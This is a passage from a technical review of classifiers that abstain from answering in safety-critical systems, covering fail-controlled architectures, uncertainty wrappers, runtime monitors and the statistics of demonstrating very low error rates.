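Results can also differ within one family of classifiers. In an experiment by Partridge and colleagues on Wisconsin, a set of breast tumour cases, probabilistic nearest neighbours gave sure and correct answers in 88.6% of cases and was unsure in the other 11.4%, so it made no confident errors. In the study by Krzanowski and colleagues, the same kind of classifier withheld no answers on Wisconsin and was confidently wrong in 2.2% of cases. The two studies used different priors for β, and they may also have differed in the agreement threshold or in how they divided the data. Technical choices like these can affect whether a classifier flags its errors.

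### Later work

Bailey and colleagues published the final version of the trauma paper in *Neural Computing and Applications* in 2007. By then, the group had widened its claims for the method. Partridge, Fieldsend and colleagues (2006) argue in *Computing with confidence* that the sure and unsure ratings can also reveal corrupted or incomplete data and unsuitable models. This use seems reasonable, since a sudden rise in unsure cases is worth investigating even when the individual ratings are imperfect. In *Confident interpretation of Bayesian decision tree ensembles for clinical applications*, Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues (2007) applied the search for one readable tree to clinical data. The group also tried its Bayesian trees on financial data.

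Few other researchers took up the envelope itself. Scopus, a database of academic publications, lists 12 citations of Bailey and colleagues' trauma paper. Other groups, including the engineers who now design "fail-controlled" classifiers, have since worked on the more general question of when a component should withhold its output.

*Bayesian averaging over decision tree models* (2018) kept the Bayesian averaging and applied it to 447,176 trauma cases from the US National Trauma Data Bank, nearly 180 times as many as in the first study. It compared the method with TRISS, the standard formula for predicting survival, which is a logistic regression on injury scores. Bayesian averaging raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.951 to 0.956. This area is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor and a random non-survivor in the right order, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell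 from 4.9% to 4.4%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive when one outcome is rare, rose from 0.564 to 0.605.

The largest gain was in calibration. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, which compares predicted and observed outcomes in groups of patients with similar predictions, fell from 223.14 to 11.59, and smaller values mean better agreement. This improvement is directly useful for abstention with a threshold based on costs. It came from the averaged probability, which the envelope was meant to improve on. The study measured ranking and calibration across all patients, so a hospital would still have to choose a threshold and count the errors that pass it.

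## The case for treating abstention as a safe failure

The Exeter group asked when a classifier should withhold its answer, while a group of dependability engineers at the University of Florence starts from the system that receives the answer. The Florence group consists of Tommaso Zoppi, Fahad Ahmed Khokhar, Andrea Ceccarelli and Andrea Bondavalli, who often work with Leonardo Montecchi in Trondheim. Engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts whose failures the system can handle, such as a missing output. In a traditional railway system, components exchange messages in regular cycles. If nothing arrives from one of them for many cycles in a row, the system treats it as faulty and moves to a safe state. This check does not catch a wrong class, which arrives on time and looks like any other message.

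Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues conclude that developers should convert a classifier's wrong outputs into missing ones rather than try to build a classifier that is never wrong. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (November 2025) separates trust from correctness, arguing that a system can safely depend on a component that sometimes declines to answer, as long as the component very rarely passes on a wrong answer. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (2026), by the same group, points out that people already rely on surgeons, drivers and pilots, who also make mistakes. The approach also suits software bought from a supplier, because many of the checks need only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

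### From two outcomes to three

A classifier that always answers has an accuracy α and an error rate ε, and the two add up to one. A check that can withhold answers splits each of them:

α = αw + φc

ε = εw + φm

Here αw is the share of cases answered correctly and εw is the residual error rate. The withheld share, φ, is the sum of φc, the share that would have been answered correctly, and φm, the share that would have been answered wrongly. Coverage is 1 − φ. A good check moves most of ε into φm and very little of α into φc.

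Two ratios describe how well it does this. The share of errors caught is φm/ε, and the share of withheld answers that were wrong is φm/φ. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, they are 80% and 40%. A designer needs both figures because a check that withholds every answer catches every error.

The equations also show that even a perfect check has to withhold the share ε of cases that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that is wrong 20% of the time can therefore safely answer at most 80% of cases. Lower accuracy then means lower coverage, and the fallback has to handle more cases.

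### Nine architectures

Khokhar and colleagues describe nine ways to build such a component, most of them adapted from older methods for making hardware and software tolerate faults.

| Where the check sits | Architecture | When it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the classifier | Input processor | A separate detector finds the input unfamiliar, corrupted or manipulated |
| After the classifier | Output processor | The highest probability is too low, or the probabilities are too evenly spread |
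| Inside or around one classifier | Self-checking classifier | A built-in measure, such as distance from the class boundary, signals doubt |
| | Watchdog timer | The classifier takes an unusually short or long time |
| | Safety wrapper | Checks on the input, the output or the computation itself signal doubt |
| Across several classifiers | Voting | Fewer than k of the n classifiers agree |
| | Weighted voting | The same, but more reliable or more confident classifiers count for more |
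| | Stacking | A further classifier, trained on the others' answers and trust scores, signals doubt |
| In a sequence of backups | Recovery blocks | Every classifier in the sequence has abstained |

Unlike the others, recovery blocks turn abstentions into answers. Suppose that a backup answers 700 of the 1,000 cases withheld in the earlier example, 600 of them correctly. Together the two classifiers give 9,500 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, with 300 abstentions. The backup cannot correct any of the first classifier's 100 errors, because it never runs on those cases. Khokhar and colleagues therefore advise starting the sequence with classifiers that make few residual errors, even if they abstain often, and ending it with those that rarely abstain.

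### The 2025 experiments

The researchers tested seven of the nine architectures. They left out the watchdog timer, because its results depend on the hardware, and the self-checking classifier, because common classifiers don't include self-checking. Three data sets contained tables of measurements from network attacks (CICIDS18), faults in a metro system (MetroPT) and errors in software services (ARANCINO), and the classifiers had to tell normal operation from abnormal. Three others contained photographs of flowers, faces and food.

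To imitate unexpected inputs in service, the researchers removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data and kept them in the test data. For the photographs, they rotated the images, changed colours, added noise or made small changes designed to mislead the classifier. These unfamiliar inputs made up 8% to 20% of each test set.

The table shows the results for a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. The output check withheld any answer with a probability below 0.8. A second tree ensemble, Extra Trees, checked the inputs.

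| Data set | Error rate, no check | Output check: withheld / residual error | Input check: withheld / residual error | Both checks: withheld / residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 12.3% | 0.1% / 12.3% | 22.2% / 2.6% | 22.3% / 2.5% |
| Metro faults | 12.6% | 0.1% / 12.6% | 12.6% / 0.0% | 12.6% / 0.0% |
| Software errors | 6.2% | 2.9% / 5.6% | 6.6% / 1.8% | 9.2% / 1.4% |

The output check caught almost none of the forest's wrong answers, because the forest gave nearly all of them a probability above 0.8. A single decision tree gave every answer a probability of 1, so the check withheld nothing. With logistic regression on the network attacks, however, the same threshold withheld 62% of the answers and left a residual error rate of 1.7%. The threshold therefore has to be set separately for each classifier.

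The input check did far better and was nearly perfect on the metro data. Oil leaks, which were absent from the forest's training data, made up about 12% of that test set, and the check flagged all of them. Since more than 99% of the withheld answers were wrong, nearly all of the forest's errors must have been oil leaks misclassified as normal operation.

Input checking lost more correct answers on the network attacks. It withheld 22.2% of the answers, and more than half of those would have been correct. This happened because an input check flags unfamiliar inputs whether or not the classifier can handle them. It flagged 83% of the unfamiliar attacks, or about 17% of the test set, but caught errors in only about 10% of the test set. So in at least 7% of all cases, the check withheld a correct answer about a kind of attack that was not in the forest's training data.

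These results depend on how the input check was trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Extra Trees learns from labelled examples, and the paper does not describe the ones used. If they included any of the attacks or faults hidden from the main classifier, the results would overstate how well the check detects new ones. The researchers also chose the 0.8 threshold after looking at the results.

The pattern reversed on the photographs. Averaged over the three sets, an input check on one neural network, DenseNet, withheld 3.2% of the answers and left a residual error rate of 18.1%. An output check on the same network withheld 32.7% and left 5.1%. In a separate table, however, this input check rejected between 83% and 99% of the altered photographs. According to the paper, those made up 20% of the test set, so the check should have withheld at least about 17% of all answers. The paper does not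 explain the discrepancy, which makes it hard to judge how well input checks work on images.

Among the combinations of classifiers, voting left the fewest errors overall. The paper recommends recovery blocks where accuracy matters most, but the more accurate of the two recovery-block versions mostly loses the ability to abstain. On the tabular data, that version ends with a plain decision tree that always gives an answer, so it never abstained on unfamiliar inputs. Without the final tree, the sequence abstained on 73% of the unfamiliar network attacks, 48% of the software errors and 98% of the oil leaks.

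Stacking gave even more correct answers on the tabular data, and it was the only architecture to improve on the original classifier's accuracy. Its final classifier learned that when the others abstained, the input was usually abnormal. With only two classes, the fact that an input is unfamiliar can suggest that it is abnormal. Stacking did poorly on the photographs, where knowing that an input is unfamiliar doesn't help identify which of nine flowers it shows.

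### The 2026 benchmark

The 2026 paper tests a safety wrapper called SPROUT, which the group first published in 2023, on 31 tabular and four image data sets. SPROUT calculates up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure for each of the classifier's answers. Some use the classifier's probabilities, others check whether the input resembles the training data, and several compare the answer with those of other classifiers. A final model, the adjudicator, uses these measures to pass the answer on or withhold it.

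The adjudicator never receives the original input, so a team can train it on some tasks and reuse it on others. For the main tabular experiments, Khokhar and colleagues ran nine classifiers on 26 data sets, producing more than 13 million examples of right and wrong answers, each with its uncertainty measures. They tested the adjudicator on five data sets excluded from its training, and repeated the procedure with five different splits. This test is harder than the one in the 2025 paper, although a team still has to fit most of the measures to data from each new task.

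SPROUT did best with logistic regression on a network data set called SDN20. The classifier alone was wrong 22.63% of the time, and SPROUT withheld 22.64% of the answers and let no errors through. On the food photographs, it reduced the error rate of a neural network called AlexNet from 16.7% to 3.3%, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it caught almost all the errors. It helped only slightly with the flowers and faces. For classifiers that learn without labelled examples, it at least halved the error rate but left many errors on one of the two data sets shown.

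The comparisons with other classifiers account for about 87% of the adjudicator's reliance on its inputs in the main tabular version and 59% in the image version, whereas the classifier's own probabilities account for 6% and 33%. Such importance scores are rough when the measures overlap, but they support the Exeter group's view that disagreement between models is informative. SPROUT compares models from different families, which the early Exeter experiments did not do.

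SPROUT's checkers include XGBoost and random forests, which are among the strongest methods for tabular data. If they can identify every error that a logistic regression makes, one of them might be a better main classifier. A fair test would compare the wrapped classifier with the best checker working alone, at the same coverage.

SPROUT's checks made classification take about four times as long for tabular data and about five times as long for images. An image classifier that needs 50 milliseconds on its own would need about 250 with SPROUT, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover another six metres in the extra 200 milliseconds.

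### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, has developed a wrapper that returns an upper bound on the chance of error instead of a yes-or-no decision. Kläs and Sembach introduced this "uncertainty wrapper" in 2019, using traffic sign recognition as the example. It accounts for three causes of error: the model's limits, poor input quality, and use outside the conditions the model was built for.

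The wrapper treats the classifier as a black box. Developers first list factors that could affect input quality and that the system can measure separately, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. An algorithm then builds a decision tree that sorts operating conditions into groups with similar error rates. The developers count the errors in each group on fresh calibration data and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. If the classifier misreads 20 of 1,000 signs in one group, the observed error rate is 2%, and the upper bound at 99% confidence is about 3.3%.

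A separate scope check estimates the chance that the system is outside its intended conditions. It might use satellite positioning to check that a classifier built for German signs is still in Germany. Suppose that u is the bound from the tree and s is an upper bound on the chance of being out of scope. If every out-of-scope answer counts as wrong, the overall bound is

1 − (1 − u)(1 − s)

With u at 3.3% and s at 1%, the chance of error is at most about 4.3%. The system can abstain if this figure exceeds the acceptable risk.

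This estimate is valuable because it does not depend on the network's own confidence. The network may assign a probability of 0.99 to its wrong reading of a sign in heavy rain, but the wrapper still reports the error rate for heavy rain. Experts can also read the tree and object to it. But every case in a group gets the same estimate, so the wrapper cannot identify a confident error on a dry, bright day, or one caused by a factor that nobody listed. Slightly more rain can also move a case into another group and abruptly change its estimate, a weakness that *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses.

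Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied the method to a classifier that identifies types of blood cell, using samples from 100 healthy donors. They scored the estimates by the average squared difference between the stated chance of error and the actual outcome, so lower is better. For one cell type, using the overall error rate as the estimate for every cell would score 0.00468, and the best wrapper scored 0.00279, about 40% lower. The calibration data contained 2.3 million measurements but came from only 33 donors. If measurements from one donor tend to go wrong together, a bound that treats them as independent will be too low. They also left out the scope check, because all the samples came from the intended use.

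The method has been used in industry, at least in trials. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project that applied it to an existing component from the automotive engineering firm IAV.

### Doer, checker and fallback

These designs share a pattern that engineers call doer, checker and fallback. The doer produces an answer, the checker decides whether the system may use it, and the fallback takes over if not. The doer can be arbitrarily complex as long as the checker and the fallback are simple enough to verify by conventional means. But in the Florence experiments, the checkers are often learned classifiers too, so a safety case must justify them with the same kind of evidence as the classifier they check.

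*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a very simple fallback for a vehicle that must keep a safe distance behind another. That distance depends partly on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, which depends on the grip between its tyres and the road. A learned model estimates this grip. An estimate that is too low is dangerous because the leading vehicle may stop sooner than the follower expects. If the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, a supervisor replaces the estimate with the highest grip that could occur.

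Abstention here requires the follower to keep a longer gap. At 25 metres per second, a leader with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs about 80 metres to stop, and one with a coefficient of 1.0 needs about 32. Switching from an estimate of 0.4 to a worst case of 1.0 therefore adds 48 metres to the required gap. If the follower slows by two metres per second, it needs 24 seconds to fall back that far, and until then it is closer than the worst case allows.

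Groß and colleagues also describe a less abrupt design, in which the model returns the chance that each possible grip value is too low. The system then picks a value for which that chance is acceptable, so the distance increases gradually with uncertainty. This works because erring in one direction is safer when estimating grip, but a classifier choosing between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" may have no safer option.

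Either design can also vary the acceptable uncertainty with the situation, for instance by allowing more at low speed, where a collision would do less harm. But ISO 26262 does not let developers divide situations so finely that the required level of safety drops inappropriately.

### When a missing answer is safe

An abstention is safe only if the system has a safe state and can reach it in time. An inspection line meets both conditions easily. If a classifier can't tell whether a part is defective, the line can set the part aside until someone has examined it. This adds delay and labour, but nobody uses the part in the meantime.

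In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026) gave a neural network an extra output for abstaining and trained it with a reward k that sets how strongly it should prefer answering to abstaining. They prove that with C classes, k has to lie between 1 and C, because the best strategy is always to abstain below that range and never to abstain above it. On 266,170 reports about medical devices submitted to the US regulator, abstaining on 10% of cases reduced the classification error by 48%. On simulated production data, abstaining on 9% reduced it by up to 63%. Neither experiment used parts from a real production line.

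Abstention leaves much less margin for error in an obstacle detector on a fast-moving car. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at seven metres per second squared. It needs about 79 metres to stop. If the detector abstains when an obstacle is 100 metres away, the car can stop in time. If it abstains at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 73 kilometres per hour. Braking is still better than carrying on, but the abstention has not made the failure safe.

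The car also cannot brake hard at every abstention. A detector that processes ten images per second and abstains on 1% of them will abstain once every ten seconds on average, and repeated emergency braking would endanger the traffic behind. The system could wait for five abstentions in a row, but that takes about half a second, in which the car travels about 15 metres. It could check another sensor, but that sensor would then have to be good enough to serve as a fallback.

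The Florence group accepts that the response to an abstention depends on the system. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues note that a car can tolerate an occasional missed reading of a traffic sign if it recognises the sign soon enough afterwards. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it has to keep flying without the answer. In other systems the fallback is a person, who needs time and information to take over.

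The best classifier for a system can depend on how serious an abstention is. In *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) found that evaluating classifiers by cost, including the cost of abstentions, favoured different ones than the usual performance measures did. A classifier that suits the inspection line may therefore be a poor choice for the car, even if both systems must recognise the same objects.

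### When all the classifiers are wrong together

Voting and cross-checking rely on another classifier to catch an error. In a common-mode failure, all the classifiers are wrong on the same input. If they also output the same wrong class, a voting system gives that answer its highest trust score.

In the 2025 experiments, Khokhar and colleagues measured this with the "double fault" rate, the share of cases that both components in a pair answer wrongly. One pair was a random forest and an XGBoost classifier, each with its own checks. Their residual error rates on the tabular data averaged 2.7% and 2.6%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.1% of cases. The reported double fault rate was 3%, rounded to a whole per cent, so the two let through nearly all the same errors. Both classifiers are built from decision trees, and both used the same type of input checker.

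Choosing less similar methods reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. A decision tree and a logistic regression, each with an output check, were wrong together on about 6% of cases, compared with less than 1% if their errors had been independent. The two methods work very differently, but they had learned from the same data, from which the researchers had removed certain attacks and faults.

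Repeated readings from one sensor have the same weakness. Suppose a car photographs a traffic sign three times and each reading has a 10% chance of being wrong. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong, but if dirt on the lens caused the first error, it will probably cause the others. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, warn that such errors are usually dependent. A cautious rule is to use the highest uncertainty of any single reading, but extra photographs then never lower the estimated uncertainty.

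The researchers instead estimate the error rate for whole series of images. The wrapper records how many images the car has taken of the sign, how many different answers the classifier has given, and how often and how confidently it has given the current one. The researchers then use complete series to estimate how often such a pattern ends in a wrong answer. To calibrate and test the method, they added rain, dirt, steam and other defects to real photographs and generally kept each defect in place throughout a series. The estimates can therefore reflect errors that these defects cause in image after image, but a defect missing from the calibration series could still cause errors in every image without raising the estimate.

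## The case for relying only on measured error rates

The Exeter group's envelope and the Florence group's wrappers check each answer using signals available while the system runs, such as disagreement between models. Reliability statisticians instead want a safety claim to rest on how many errors the module made on a large number of cases like those it will meet in use. A confidence score comes from the same data and training as the predicted class it accompanies, so whatever made the class wrong may also have made the score too high. When all the Exeter models agreed on a wrong answer about a helicopter patient, the researchers discovered the error only by comparing the answer with what had happened to the patient.

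Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of measuring software failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that where engineers quantify other risks, they should also set numerical requirements for software and demonstrate that it meets them. They concluded that nobody could demonstrate this for the most demanding requirements. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

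Both papers concern conventional software. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, carry the approach over to neural networks. They define a network's probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the total probability, in use, of the inputs it gets wrong:

pfd = Σ O(x), over all inputs x that the network misclassifies

Here O(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x occurs in use. The same network therefore has different failure probabilities on a motorway and in a city centre. Tests of an abstaining classifier should evaluate it together with its abstention threshold.

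### The rule of three

Suppose a module errs with probability p on each case, independently of the others. The probability of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, an error-free run is strong evidence that the true error rate is lower than p. Setting it equal to 5% gives the number of cases needed:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 is ln 20 (2.996) rounded, and for small p the denominator, ln(1 − p), is very close to −p. Equivalently, if there are no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

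A team needs about 30,000 answered cases without an error to bound the accepted error rate at 1 in 10,000. If the classifier answers 60% of cases, the team has to collect about 50,000. Bounding the residual error rate at the same level takes only about 30,000 collected cases, because a withheld case also counts as a trial without a wrong answer.

The requirement grows quickly if the test allows errors. The figures below use the same bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

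| Errors among the answered cases | Answered cases needed | Cases to collect at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 79,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 105,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 175,000 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 cases, finds an error and then extends the test to 47,000, the classifier has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

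Testing takes even more cases when hazards are rare, because only cases that contain a hazard can show whether the classifier misses hazards. If 2% of cases contain one, showing that the classifier misses fewer than 1 in 100, the highest miss rate SIL 2 allows, takes 300 hazardous cases without a miss, and so about 15,000 cases in all. Showing that it meets the limit for SIL 3 takes ten times as many.

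Retraining and retesting a classifier until it passes weakens the statistical evidence unless the team corrects for the repeated tests. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-case test. If a team trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Kaindl and Kramer propose a loop of this kind, in which the team adds training data and estimates the error again until the bound is low enough. They warn of a different problem, that adding hand-picked difficult cases may break the match between training and test data. The team also cannot add up the test cases from successive versions because, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested.

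The labels have to be more accurate than the classifier. If human labellers are wrong once in 1,000 cases, a test set of 30,000 contains about 30 wrong labels, while the test allows no errors. The team can re-examine every case where the classifier and the label disagree, but it will miss cases where both are wrong in the same way.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation requires some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this figure as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from any one such system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

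Under the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one dangerous failure per billion hours by testing requires three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 test vehicles running continuously would take 34 years, and the software could not change during that time. For a camera system that classifies one image per second, the same rate is one dangerous error in 3.6 trillion images, so the team would need to test it on nearly 11 trillion labelled images without a dangerous error.

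Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics. An observer who begins with no beliefs about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system this probability of surviving another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To give it the same chance of running a billion more, the observer must first see it run a billion without failure. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

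Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take just 16 days. This exception may not help a classifier, even one that can process stored images quickly, because someone has to collect the images and determine the right answer for each. Butler and Finelli note that checking the answers often takes longer than running the program.

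Other kinds of evidence do not close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as testing revealed it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, it still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing the next time.

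In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. Requirements had since become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B twenty years earlier. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this left doubts about the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an output is correct. Some readers had credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can demonstrate. They objected that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can feasibly collect.

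### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three leaves out everything that an assessor knows before the test. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, make this criticism of earlier calculations of the very long distances that self-driving cars would have to cover. Ordinary Bayesian inference could use such knowledge, but it requires a complete prior distribution, and nobody has evidence for the probability of every possible failure rate. Zhao, Banks and colleagues warn that standard "neutral" priors also contain unjustified assumptions, which can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

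Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. For example, the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and has no view on how the probability is spread within that range or above it.
2. Among all the priors that fit these beliefs, the method finds the one least favourable to the claim. Suppose that the claim is a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 and the test runs without a failure. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, where a clean run is least likely within the good range. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a module that violates the claim has the best chance of passing.
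3. Bayes' rule updates this prior with the test results.
4. The assessor reports the resulting confidence, which is the lowest that the stated beliefs and the test allow.

With prior confidence a in a target ε, a claimed limit b and n cases without a failure, the result is

confidence = a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In the example, the assessor's confidence in the target starts at 90% and reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean cases, compared with 30,000 for 95% confidence under the rule of three. The first 95% describes the assessor's belief, while the second reflects how often the test procedure would mislead. The assessor does need fewer cases, but entirely because of the prior. Starting from 50% confidence, the assessor would need about 32,700 cases, more than under the rule of three.

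The prior belief must also concern a stricter target than the claim. If ε equals b, the two powers in the formula cancel and no amount of testing raises the confidence above a.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the method could reduce road testing to a feasible amount when assessors are already fairly confident in the vehicle. That confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. In their example, a 1,000-hour test can support a median time to failure of a million hours only for someone who essentially believed that figure already. Zhao, Banks and colleagues hope to derive the prior from the steps of developing a neural network, including checks of its robustness, but they list several parts of this as open problems. If an assessor sets the confidence at 90% because the engineering practice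 was good, much of the safety argument depends on that judgement rather than on the test, and the judgement is harder to check.

### A monitor that makes two kinds of error

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when the records of past failures lack detail. Its example is a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, for one software version and one set of driving conditions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice (false alarms) and allows a dangerous manoeuvre twice (misses).

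Even this log would take work to compile. If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre, analysts can usually see from later data whether that was right. If it braked, that changed what happened next, so they have to simulate what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad treat the resulting labels as correct.

In the main scenario, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total error rate is at most 1.09 in 10 billion and wants 95% confidence in a somewhat looser limit. The target is illustrative and does not come from a standard. By the formula above, reaching 95% confidence in a limit of twice the target would take about 6.9 billion decisions without an error. At ten decisions per second, one vehicle would need 22 years and a fleet of 1,000 about eight days. Whether the log can record error types doesn't matter if no error occurs.

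A single error by the monitor lowers the assessor's confidence. Four theorems give the lowest confidence the assessor can justify for different combinations of records and beliefs. The table shows how many more error-free decisions would restore 95% confidence if the error came after about 900 billion decisions without one.

| | Belief: the total error rate is not below a tiny minimum | Belief: neither kind of error is rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
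|---|---|---|
| Log does not record the type of error | About 10 billion (Theorem 1) | About 10 billion (Theorem 2) |
| Log records the type of error | No number is enough (Theorem 3) | About 10 trillion (Theorem 4) |

A million vehicles, each making ten decisions per second for an hour a day, would produce 10 billion decisions in less than a day and 10 trillion in about nine months.

The reason is the worst prior. Suppose the error was a false alarm. Under the weaker belief, a good monitor (one that meets its target) might never give false alarms and err only by missing hazards. The worst prior assumes that all good monitors are like this, so a single false alarm proves that the monitor is bad, and no later success can change that. Under the stronger belief, false alarms from a good monitor are very unlikely but possible, so confidence can recover slowly. If the log records only "one error",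 neither argument applies, because even a good monitor would eventually make some kind of error.

An assessor who has only the coarse log and uses the worst prior for it may not get the most cautious result. Another assessor with the same beliefs and the full log could justify far less confidence, because the worst case depends on the evidence used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible division of the errors by type and reporting the lowest result. Two errors of unknown type can be divided in three ways.

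The size of the gap does not depend very strongly on the minimum of 1 in 10¹⁵, so a large gap remains even if one objects that no sensible assessor believes good monitors almost never give false alarms. If the assessor could justify a minimum of 1 in 10¹¹ for each kind of error, about a tenth of the target, the same formulas would still require nearly 3 trillion further decisions. Developers should record the type of each error from the start, which is easy to do and useful anyway because misses and false alarms have different consequences.

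The paper also tests the assumption that successive decisions are independent. When the calculation allows for some doubt about this assumption, confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100 first rises as error-free decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long run without errors can mean that the monitor is good, but it can also mean that the vehicle has been in easy conditions throughout. More driving of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the assessor has to vary the conditions.

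### Choosing the threshold with a guarantee

Someone who trusts only counted errors can still use a confidence score, as long as they use it only to rank cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a network's score to decide which cases the network answers, and a count of errors to bound how many of those answers are wrong.

The team collects m labelled cases that played no part in the training and sorts them by score. An algorithm then tries k thresholds, homing in on the lowest one that meets the target, where k is log₂ m rounded up. At each threshold, it counts the answered cases, m′, and the errors among them, e. It then finds the error rate b at which e errors or fewer would have a probability of only δ/k:

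Σ C(m′, j) bʲ (1 − b)^(m′−j) = δ/k, summed from j = 0 to j = e

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true accepted error rate is no higher than b at any of the thresholds tried. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, so the chance that any of the k bounds fails is at most δ. The theorem holds for any score, but a poor score reduces coverage because it mixes wrong answers with right ones. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate was 10% when the score was the highest class probability and more than 20% when the score was based on repeated runs with parts of the network switched off at random.

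With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m′ = δ/k, which is the rule of three with a stricter confidence level. The level is stricter because the team chooses the threshold and tests it on the same data. For a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence and 60% coverage, the team would need about 58,000 answers without an error, so it would have to collect about 97,000 cases. It could instead choose the threshold on one sample and test it on 50,000 fresh cases.

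Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 photographs to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence. At that threshold, the network classified 78.2% of the photographs and got 0.79% of those wrong, and they report an upper bound of 0.99% on the true error rate. On another 5,000 photographs, the network classified 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

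The reported bound seems too low. The percentages correspond to about 31 errors in 3,911 answers, for which the equation gives an upper bound of about 1.3% for a single threshold and about 1.5% after correcting for trying 13 thresholds. Guaranteeing 1% would allow only about 17 errors in that many answers, which would mean withholding more photographs. The theorem is unaffected, but a team that copied the published coverage into a safety case would be claiming more coverage than the 1% guarantee supports.

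These bounds treat every error alike. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, instead limit only the dangerous error, in which the classifier declares an unsafe case safe. Their method shrinks the region of inputs that the classifier declares safe until few enough unsafe test cases remain inside it. For a limit ε and confidence 1 − δ, a sufficient number of cases is

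n ≥ (7.47/ε) ln(1/δ)

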